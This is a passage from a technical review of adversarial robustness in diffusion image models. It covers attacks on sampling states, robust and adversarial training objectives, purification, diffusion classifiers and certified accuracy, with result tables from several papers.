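To test robustness, Briglia and colleagues attacked the intermediate states while the model was generating images from pure noise. At each attacked step, they searched for the perturbation that would most change the average of the next state. No pixel value could move by more than the standard deviation of the noise the sampler adds at that step. This standard deviation ranges from 0.01 to 0.14 on the linear schedule. They present the attack as an analytical tool rather than a practical threat.

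They ran a one-step attack, a 20-step PGD attack, and a PGD attack that averages the gradient over five random draws (EOT). The table gives the FID for attacks on some or all of the 1,000 sampling steps.

| Steps attacked | Standard, one-step | Robust, one-step | Standard, PGD | Robust, PGD | Standard, PGD with EOT | Robust, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 49.8 | 19.29 | 55.7 | 22.7 | 57.6 | 25.9 |
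| 500 | 131.7 | 52.0 | 134.5 | 55.8 | 132.7 | 61.2 |
| 750 | 190.4 | 90.7 | 200.3 | 98.1 | 195.99 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 | 243.4 | 127.7 | 248.1 | 128.6 | 248.6 | 132.6 |

The robust model's FID is at most about half the standard model's in nearly every comparison, but the increase over each model's clean score is more informative. When PGD with EOT attacks 500 steps, FID rises by about 125 points for the standard model and 33 for the robust one, assuming these are the clean CIFAR-10 models from the previous table. This large difference comes from changing only the training objective.

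Under the same assumption, attacking 250 steps appears to improve the robust model's image quality. Its FID is 25.9 under the strongest attack and 19.29 under the weakest, both better than its clean FID of 28.68. The paper does not explain this improvement. It also does not name the dataset used for the attacks or specify whether those models were trained on clean images, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

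If they are comparable, over-smoothing is a likely cause. The robust model's clean images lack fine variation, and a moderate disturbance during sampling may restore some of it. Noise in the training data also improved the model's FID, as did cutting the number of sampling steps from 1,000 to 500, which lowered it from 28.68 to 24.34. Briglia and colleagues observed better object detail and brighter colours in the 500-step images. A low FID under a mild attack would then partly reflect how far the clean images were from the real ones. The results for 500 or more attacked steps are better evidence of robustness because the attack clearly damages both models in that range.

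The attack maximises the change in the next state rather than in the final image, so it may miss small disturbances that later steps amplify. More iterations cannot correct this, because they optimise the same objective. The stronger versions of the attack barely improve on the one-step version, and EOT does slightly less damage than plain PGD to the standard model at 500 and 750 steps.

An equivariant denoiser should also remove perturbations from an image that someone wants to edit, because its predicted clean image changes less when the input changes. But it would remove some wanted changes for the same reason. The attacks on sampling states test neither effect.

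### The same target from distributional robustness

A denoiser trains on real images with added noise, but during sampling it has to work on its own imperfect output, even without an attacker. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) set out to reduce this mismatch in *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* and arrived at nearly the same training target.

They first show that the errors of successive steps can add up, so the bound on the distance between generated and real data grows with every step. Ordinary training controls the error of a single step well only if the noisy data are Gaussian or consecutive states are very close together. Neither condition holds in practice, because real images are not Gaussian and fast samplers take large steps.

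Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss over all input distributions close to the real one. "Close" here means within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the distribution produced by the sampler lies within this range, a small worst-case loss also covers the inputs that the denoiser will actually receive. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to predicting noise from suitably perturbed inputs. Because the right perturbation is unknown but probably small, they replace it with the worst one up to a length $\eta$:

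$$\min_\theta\;\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\|\delta_t\|\le\eta}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta_t,t)-\epsilon-\frac{\delta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\right\|^2\right].$$

The theorem covers the problem before this replacement, so the final loss is only a practical substitute. Here $\delta_t$ is the displacement of the noisy image, so $\delta_t/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ is the same quantity as $d$ in the equivariance loss. But Wang and colleagues use a different target from that loss, the true noise plus the perturbation, which is simpler and which Briglia and colleagues rejected.

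They also avoid most of the extra computation. Each gradient computation updates both the perturbation and the network, so each batch of images is used for three or five updates as the perturbation gets stronger. With the same number of network updates, this was 2.6 times as fast as PGD-based adversarial training and gave similar or better results.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned existing pixel-space models on adversarial noise and compared them with models trained by ordinary fine-tuning and by an earlier method, ADM-IP, with the same training budget. ADM-IP adds Gaussian perturbations to the input but still trains the model to predict the original noise, which amounts to an invariant target. The table gives FID on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels for the random sampler DDPM and the deterministic sampler DDIM.

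| Fine-tuning | DDPM, 5 steps | DDPM, 50 steps | DDIM, 5 steps | DDIM, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.92 | 5.30 | 60.07 | 5.65 |
| Ordinary | 78.87 | 5.26 | 60.32 | 5.48 |
| Random perturbation, original target | 67.12 | 3.83 | 76.51 | 6.94 |
| Adversarial perturbation, shifted target | 45.65 | 4.01 | 43.04 | 4.67 |

Adversarial training helps most with five sampling steps, where the mismatch is largest. With DPM-Solver, a faster sampler, it lowered the five-step FID from 27.72 to 17.36. Ordinary fine-tuning changed little, so the gains do not come from longer training. However, with DDPM on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning had a slightly better five-step FID than adversarial training, at 36.91 against 37.15.

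Training with the original target and random perturbations helped the DDPM sampler but hurt DDIM. The harm to DDIM could be a milder form of the harm that the invariance penalty causes, though the two methods differ in both the target and how perturbations are chosen. The improvement with DDPM shows that training on an incorrect target can still partly compensate for a sampler's errors.

Adversarial training improved FID for Wang and colleagues but made it much worse for Briglia and colleagues on clean data. One plausible reason is that Wang and colleagues used smaller perturbations. They took at most five steps of length 0.5 or less, so the whole perturbation has a length of at most 2.5. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 3.5, and a random perturbation within Briglia and colleagues' limit has a length of about 17 at an SNR of 1. In the Gaussian example, small perturbations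 reduce the variation in the images very little. Wang and colleagues also started from well-trained models, which may have helped preserve detail.

Both groups found that robust training reduces the loss of image quality from skipping sampling steps. When Briglia and colleagues used 300 steps instead of 1,000, FID was 224.38 for their standard model and 37.89 for the robust one. Like an attack, errors from skipped steps move the state away from the inputs seen in training, but nobody chooses them to do the most damage. Despite its title, the paper by Wang and colleagues reports only image quality in its main experiments, and Briglia and colleagues point out that it does not demonstrate resistance to attacks. Its results are therefore evidence of robustness only to sampling errors.

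### Training purifiers on what misleads a classifier

A purifier has a more specific task, since its output only has to lead the next network to the right label. Liu and colleagues designed their Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT) for this purpose. It fine-tunes an existing denoiser in four steps:

1. Estimate the clean image from a perturbed noisy one in a single denoising step, and pass the estimate to a classifier.
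2. Adjust the perturbation to raise the classifier's loss. Repeat this five times with fresh noise.
3. Replace the values of the perturbation with values from a Gaussian sample of the same size, matched by rank, so that the largest takes the place of the largest and so on.
4. Mix the result with ordinary noise and train the denoiser to recover the original image.

With $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for the perturbation after step 3, the noisy image is

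$$x'_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{1-\kappa_t^2}\;\epsilon+\kappa_t\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}\right),$$

where $\kappa_t$ is $0.03\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$, up to a maximum of 0.3. To recover $x_0$, the network has to predict the ordinary noise and the adversarial part together, so this target is also equivariant. Below an SNR of 100, the choice of $\kappa_t$ has the same effect as adding a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 4/255, to the clean image. ADDT therefore trains for an attack on the input image, unlike the loss of Briglia and colleagues, which perturbs sampling states by much larger amounts.

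The table gives accuracy before and after ADDT. The perturbation limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and each test uses 1,024 images. The weaker attack takes 20 PGD steps with 10 random draws, and the stronger one takes 200 steps with 20 draws.

| Purifier and data | Clean images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.26% → 89.94% | 55.96% → 62.11% | 48.93% → 55.76% |
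| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 85.94% → 85.64% | 47.27% → 51.46% | 41.02% → 46.19% |
| DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 88.96% → 88.18% | 43.16% → 47.85% | 36.23% → 41.11% |
| ImageNet | 80.31% → 80.20% | 46.92% → 48.02% | 35.31% → 35.83% |

On CIFAR-10, ADDT adds 4 to 7 points of robust accuracy and hardly affects clean accuracy. The gain varies with the attack, and for DiffPure it was only about 2 points, from 56.25% to 58.20%, under a version of AutoAttack that Liu and colleagues corrected for random defences. The ImageNet gains are smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points, so they could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger datasets may need bigger models and more training data.

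The fine-tuned denoisers also did better in the deterministic white-box test, where the attacker knows every random draw in advance. The denoiser itself therefore removes more of the perturbation, and the gain does not come only from randomness hiding the best attack direction. The gain also extends to classifiers not used in training, so one purifier can protect several classifiers.

Training on adversarial noise harms image quality less than the equivariance loss does. It raised the DDPM model's FID from 3.196 to 5.190, while fine-tuning on clean images alone raised it to 3.500. The rank-matching step accounts for much of the smaller loss in quality. When Liu and colleagues instead trained with ordinary perturbations under a per-pixel limit, FID rose to 13.608. Robust accuracy under the weaker attack was slightly higher with these perturbations (52.64%) than with the Gaussian ones (51.46%).

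The result most relevant to perceptual objectives comes from Liu and colleagues, who repeated the fine-tuning with perturbations that raise the denoising error instead of the classifier's loss. Robust accuracy with the DDPM purifier was 46.97%, no better than the original model's 47.27%. With DDIM it fell from 43.16% to 40.92%, while perturbations that mislead the classifier raised it to 47.85%. Purification therefore improved when training targeted errors in recognisable content, but not when it targeted the largest denoising errors. P2 and min-SNR use no perturbations and only reweight ordinary denoising error, so this experiment gives little reason to expect them to improve purification. A perceptual loss compares features closer to those a classifier uses and could in principle be combined with adversarial perturbations, but ADDT's gains come from a classifier trained on labels, not from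 a measure of what people notice.

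## What has been tested about loss weights, noise levels and robustness

A direct test would attack two diffusion models that differ only in P2 weighting, min-SNR weighting or the use of a perceptual loss. Eight searches of arXiv, as it stood in early October 2026, found no such test. Some queries paired P2, min-SNR and noise-level weighting with adversarial robustness, or perceptual losses with attacks. Others were for differently weighted models under the same PGD attack and for work on diffusion classifiers. The searches covered only arXiv, so a test could have been published elsewhere.

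Some papers compare training losses but do not measure robustness. Hang and colleagues trained models that differ only in their loss weights and compared their training error and FID. In an appendix, Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues compared several perceptual losses on a latent model by image quality and amount of computation. When they computed Lin and Yang's self-perceptual loss at depths 8, 16 and 28 of the network, FID was 5.82, 13.40 and 10.43. The features that a perceptual loss compares therefore strongly affect image quality, and they could affect robustness as well.

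*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tests an attack on a diffusion model with a modified training procedure. It trains Stable Diffusion on images with PGD perturbations, uses the model as a classifier, and reports 70.02% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. This training is adversarial rather than perceptual, and the attack computed its perturbations on a ResNet50 instead of the diffusion model. Perturbations computed on the diffusion model itself would probably lower its accuracy further.

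*We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) varies the loss weights used to train a noise-predicting transformer and examines the effect inside the network. The transformer developed normally with neutral weights and with weights that favoured clean images. With weights that favoured noisy images, the division of work between its layers degenerated. The suggested reason is that predicting the noise in an almost pure-noise input is trivial, so the network can do almost nothing and still get a low loss.

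This supports the premise that loss weights change what a real network learns, though the experiment did not measure how the network responds to attacks. It also complicates using attacks on internal features, such as AtkPDM, to compare models. The same layer may serve different functions in two models trained with different loss weights, so an attack on that layer could affect them differently even if neither model is more robust overall.

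### How a diffusion classifier works

Loss weights affect a diffusion classifier directly, because it uses the weighted denoising loss to choose a label. It needs a denoiser that accepts a label as an extra input, and it works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image $x$ at several noise levels.
2. For each possible label $y$, run the denoiser on these noisy images with that label as input.
3. Measure the squared distance between each predicted clean image and $x$.
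4. Multiply each distance by the weight $w_t$ of its noise level and add up the results.
5. Pick the label with the smallest total.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, write the noisy image as $x_t = x+\sigma_t\epsilon$, so the SNR is $1/\sigma_t^2$. With $\hat{x}_y$ for the clean image predicted under label $y$, the total error and the resulting probability are

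$$E_y(x)=\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|\hat{x}_y(x_t,t)-x\|^2,\qquad p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E_y(x)/(DT)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{-E_{y'}(x)/(DT)}},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $T$ the number of noise levels. If the weights come from the likelihood bound, $-E_y$ approximates the log-likelihood of the image given the label, and the second formula is Bayes' rule with all labels equally likely beforehand.

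*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) says the main obstacle to using the method on large datasets is that the denoiser has to run once for every label at every noise level. Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by using the same noise draws for every label. Some draws make an image harder to denoise whatever the label, and sharing them removes much of that variation from the comparison between labels. On CIFAR-10, eight noise levels were then enough to maintain accuracy on clean images.

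An attacker has to change the comparison between labels, which is different from raising the denoising error. For two labels $a$ and $b$,

$$E_a-E_b=\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\|\hat{x}_a\|^2-\|\hat{x}_b\|^2-2(\hat{x}_a-\hat{x}_b)^{\top}x\right].$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ has cancelled. A perturbation that raises the denoising error equally under every label doesn't change the predicted label. A training objective could therefore lower the denoising error of attacked images without making the classifier more accurate on them.

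Researchers connected generative classifiers with perceptual losses before diffusion models became popular. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) built a generative classifier on the features of a convolutional network. It suggests the method succeeded because distances between these features match human judgements of similarity. It also warns that the match is imperfect, so an attacker with full access to the model might find a tiny change to an image that moves its features close to those of the wrong class.

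### Certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation shorter than some radius $R$ can change the predicted label. It holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented, so it avoids the problem of mistaking a weak attack for a robust model. Chen and colleagues prove that an ordinary diffusion classifier has a certified radius of at least

$$R=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,T\,(p_A-p_B)}{\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}+2/\sqrt{D}\right)\sum_t w_t/\sigma_t},$$

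where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the predicted label and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of any other.

The proof relies on the fact that averaging a bounded function over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ produces a function whose slope is at most proportional to $1/\sigma_t$, however erratic the original was. Light noise therefore smooths the classifier very little, and putting more weight on lightly noised images makes the guaranteed radius smaller.

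Chen and colleagues measured this effect by changing the weights. With the original weights, the average radius was 0.0002, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Equal weights raised it to 0.009, and ignoring all noise levels with $\sigma_t\le 0.5$ raised it to 0.156. The last change removes most or all of the clean-up stage, depending on how the pixel values are scaled, so it resembles an extreme version of P2.

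This result looks the most like support for perceptual weighting, but the weights change only when the classifier is used. The denoiser is the same throughout, so it has learned just as much about fine detail, and the classifier leaves out its predictions for nearly clean images. Chen and colleagues also caution that the certified radius is only a lower bound on the true radius. They expect that true robustness could even fall with these weights, because the classifier then uses only noisier images.

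The certified radius also depends on the overall size of the weights, which makes comparisons between weightings unreliable. Doubling every weight doubles every $E_y$, so the predicted label stays the same for every image, attacked or not. But the sum in the formula's denominator doubles too. If the classifier is already nearly certain, $p_A-p_B$ cannot grow enough to compensate, and the certified radius falls by almost half. Part of the increase that Chen and colleagues measured could therefore come from the overall size of the weights.

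To get larger certificates, they turned to randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_\tau$ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most frequent label. If that label's share of the copies is at least $p_A$ and no other label's share exceeds $p_B$, the radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma_\tau}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

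where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An ordinary diffusion classifier expects a clean image, so it does not fit into this scheme. The version by Chen and colleagues first estimates the clean image from the noisy copy in one denoising step. It then adds more noise to the copy and picks the label under which the denoiser's predictions stay closest to that first estimate.

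The tests used existing diffusion models and 512 images from each dataset. The table gives certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given length. DensePure, the strongest earlier method on CIFAR-10, purifies the noisy copies and passes them to a separate classifier.

| Dataset and method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
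|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, DensePure | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, diffusion classifier | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

The classifier used at the first three radii had a clean accuracy of 91.2% on CIFAR-10, and the one used at the last radius had 77.3%. These radii are small by the standards of most attack studies. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74 on this scale, well beyond the largest radius in the table. A radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of at most about 2.3/255.

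The certificates depend on the added noise and on how accurately the classifier labels noisy images, so a better denoiser gives a larger radius. They therefore don't support the premise that a model is more robust when it has learned less about fine detail. P2 could still help indirectly, because it shifts training towards the noise levels that the classifier needs. Chen and colleagues used $\sigma_\tau$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to SNRs of 4, 1 and 0.25 on the pixel scale from −1 to 1, and the classifier needs only these noise levels and heavier ones.

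Chen and colleagues tested whether the choice of diffusion model affects certified robustness, which is the closest they came to comparing training objectives. They took an earlier experiment, in which a diffusion model denoises an image and a separate classifier labels it, and repeated it with a different diffusion model. Certified accuracy was 76.56% at a radius of 0.25 and 41.01% at 0.75, compared with 73.8% and 41.6% in the original. They conclude that the choice of model matters little, but the two models differ in size and parameterisation, and these differences could have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

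### Matching the classifier's weights to the training weights

Chen and colleagues also found that a diffusion classifier works best with the weights used in training. They tested this on a model called EDM. Its effective training weight at each noise level is an explicit loss factor multiplied by how often training draws that level. The table shows this one trained model's accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images with different classifier weights.

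| Classifier weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full training weights | 94.92% |
| Training frequency only | 93.75% |
| $1/\sigma_t$ | 90.23% |
| Loss factor only | 88.67% |
| Equal | 85.76% |
| Likelihood bound | 44.53% |

The experiment involved no attack, so these figures measure only accuracy on clean images. They all come from one denoiser trained with one set of loss weights. They therefore cannot show whether different loss weights would make a model more robust, or even more accurate.

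The likelihood weights might do badly for any denoiser, however it was trained, because they emphasize nearly clean images, where Ganz and colleagues found that the label makes almost no difference to the prediction. It is therefore uncertain whether matching the classifier weights to the training weights is what matters. Testing this would require training a second model with different loss weights and checking whether its best classifier weights change accordingly.

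Earlier classifiers did not always use the training weights. According to *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025), previous work used either equal weights or $w_t=e^{-7t}$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Researchers found the second formula by trial, based on how well it classified the training images of CIFAR-100. It gives the lightest noise about 1,100 times the weight of the heaviest. These choices do not contradict the result of Chen and colleagues, because the earlier classifiers used other diffusion models.

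Matching each classifier's weights to its model's training weights would complicate a direct test of P2, because the two classifiers would then differ in more than their denoisers. With equal weights on noise prediction, a level with $\sigma_t=0.1$ contributes 1,000 to the sum $\sum_t w_t/\sigma_t$, but with P2 weights at $\gamma=1$ it contributes 9.9. The P2 classifier could therefore have a larger certificate even if both denoisers made identical predictions. A fair test would run each denoiser with both sets of weights, attack all four combinations, and compare the denoisers under the same weights.

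### Features from different noise levels and layers

An ordinary classifier can also take a denoiser's internal features as input. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to an image up to a chosen step, ran a frozen denoiser once, and took the features of one block. They trained only a small head on these features, either one linear layer or one attention layer. The denoiser for CIFAR-10 was a model of the kind introduced by Ho and colleagues, trained without labels or adversarial images.

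The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for block 8, where robust accuracy was usually highest. The SNR values follow from the linear schedule.

| Step | SNR | Attention, clean | Attention, PGD | Attention, AutoAttack | Linear, clean | Linear, PGD | Linear, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 530 | 88% | 2% | – | 81% | 61% | 4% |
| 30 | 85 | 85% | 25% | – | 77% | 49% | 5% |
| 50 | 34 | 81% | 34% | 46% | – | – | – |
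| 90 | 11 | 73% | 39% | 56% | 64% | 35% | – |

Yagoda and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps with settings from an earlier paper, but they do not state the perturbation limit. For comparison, a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 in the usual way had 97.88% accuracy on clean images, 0.27% under this PGD attack and 0% under AutoAttack.

With the attention head, more noise lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, although under the stronger attacks robust accuracy peaked around step 150 (SNR about 3.7) and then declined. Nie and colleagues had similarly found that purification needs more noise against stronger perturbations. These effects all occur within the clean-up stage.

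The linear head shows the opposite trend under PGD, but its apparent robustness at steps 10 and 30 was almost entirely due to PGD missing adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. The effect of the layer also shrinks under AutoAttack. At step 10, the linear head's accuracy under PGD was 61% with block 8 and 6% with block 7, but under AutoAttack it was 4% and 5%. These figures are consistent with Yagoda and colleagues' conclusion that the noise level matters more than the layer.

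AutoAttack's results for the attention head are not credible either. AutoAttack includes a version of PGD called APGD, and it counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack in the set. Accuracy under AutoAttack should therefore be no higher than under APGD alone. But at step 90, the reported accuracy is 56% under AutoAttack and 44% under APGD. The classifier draws fresh noise for each input, which probably made at least one of the attacks unreliable.

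Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, later re-tested the attention head at step 50 using EOT, and its accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%. They did not report re-testing the other steps. Heavier noise also makes the gradient more random, so measured robustness could be rising with noise partly because attacks become harder to carry out.

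The 10-step PGD attack used on ImageNet may also have been too weak. On CIFAR-10, a 10-step PGD attack left the diffusion-based classifiers' accuracy almost unchanged. The attention head at step 50 had 81% accuracy under that attack and 34% under the 20-step attack. On ImageNet, a linear head at step 90 had 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% under the 10-step attack, while an attention head at step 150 had 74.3% and 39.0%.

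Yagoda and colleagues also built object detectors from diffusion features. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, raising the noise from step 60 to step 120 lowered the detection score of a convolutional head from 59.24 to 45.43 on clean images. Under an attack on the predicted labels, the score was 36.46 at step 60, 28.48 at step 90 and 41.85 at step 120. The paper gives the same four scores at step 120 for a second type of head, so one set may be an error.

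If the attention head's trend holds under better attacks, it would support the premise that small perturbations act like imperceptible detail, because they would do the most damage at the noise levels that affect only such detail. The noise does not simply hide the perturbations, because with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 images, the KL divergence could still be about 65 at step 90. But the denoiser and its training weights were the same at every step, so the trend does not show whether training with less weight on nearly clean images would make a model more robust.

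### Aligning classifiers with diffusion features

Huang and colleagues avoided the problem of randomness by fixing the noise. They trained a linear layer on the frozen features of an EDM model and attacked the resulting classifier with perturbations of different sizes. It withstood small perturbations better than a classifier trained in the usual way, but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one.

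They also analysed which spatial frequencies the attacks used. An attack uses the frequencies the classifier is most sensitive to. For each classifier, they computed perturbations with 20 steps of PGD, at limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and averaged the size of their Fourier transforms. The perturbations against the diffusion features contained less high-frequency change than those against a standard classifier, much like the perturbations against an adversarially trained one. The ImageNet model was a latent diffusion model, so its encoder may have affected that result.

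This denoiser had low sensitivity to high frequencies, which perceptual objectives are argued to produce, even though it was trained without P2, min-SNR or a perceptual loss. Fairly ordinary denoising training may therefore already provide part of the benefit. The experiment did not include a model with a perceptual objective, so it is still unknown how much one could add.

Huang and colleagues then used the diffusion features to improve adversarial training. While the classifier trained on perturbed images, they added REPA's alignment loss, with the frozen diffusion model as the teacher. The teacher's features came from the clean image with a little noise added. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack improved on every dataset:

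- On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, it rose from 55.27% to 57.71% without synthetic training images, and from 67.31% to 67.86% with 20 million of them.
- On CIFAR-100 with the same limit, it rose from 35.72% to 36.27%.
- On ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, it rose from 54.34% to 56.42% for a convolutional network and from 54.88% to 55.53% for a transformer.

Clean accuracy also rose. Longer training alone can provide some of the gain in robust accuracy at 8/255. With one million synthetic images, alignment raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%, but doubling the training time without alignment raised it to 63.96%. The benefit of alignment was clearer for perturbations limited by total length, which the classifier had not trained on. Accuracy against these rose from 66.70% to 69.19%, and longer training did not help.

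Huang and colleagues also varied the noise level at which they took the features. The table adds each level's SNR, assuming pixel values from −1 to 1, and the weight that P2 with $\gamma=1$ would give that level in training.

| Noise level $\sigma_t$ | SNR | P2 weight | Per-pixel limit 8/255 | Total length up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | – | – | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.002 | 64.30% | 68.65% |
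| 0.1 | 100 | 0.010 | 64.09% | 69.19% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.059 | 64.07% | 68.52% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.200 | 63.91% | 68.43% |

The noise level made little difference, and features from nearly clean images were at least as useful as those from noisier ones. This weakens the idea that a denoiser learns only fragile detail under light noise. P2 would train the denoiser very little at these low noise levels, which might make its features there less useful, though the network could still learn them from training at other levels. Comparing a P2 teacher with its equally weighted counterpart would show whether they are less useful. It would not show whether the teacher itself is robust, because the experiment only measures how well its features train another network.

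The two diffusion teachers compared on CIFAR-10 differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training objective. Robust accuracy was 64.09% with EDM and 63.60% with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion's encoder was trained with a perceptual loss, but the two models also learned from different images, and EDM had the advantage of training on CIFAR-10 itself.

In a more informative control, Huang and colleagues kept the architecture and the noise but trained the encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, then used it as the teacher. The aligned classifier's robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% without any alignment, and it became more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Noisy inputs alone therefore do not explain the benefit of diffusion features. Denoising requires a network to represent much more about the image than its label, so this result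 fits poorly with the premise that learning less detail leads to more robustness.

Huang and colleagues also tried features from three vision networks, including DINOv3, a successor to the network that REPA uses. Adversarial training collapsed within a few epochs with all three, even after they reduced the weight of the alignment loss to a twelfth. They suspect that these features change too much when the input changes, because the networks never learned to denoise. REPA trains a diffusion model to predict features of this kind from noisy images, so the diffusion model's features might be more stable, but nobody appears to have tested a REPA model as the teacher.
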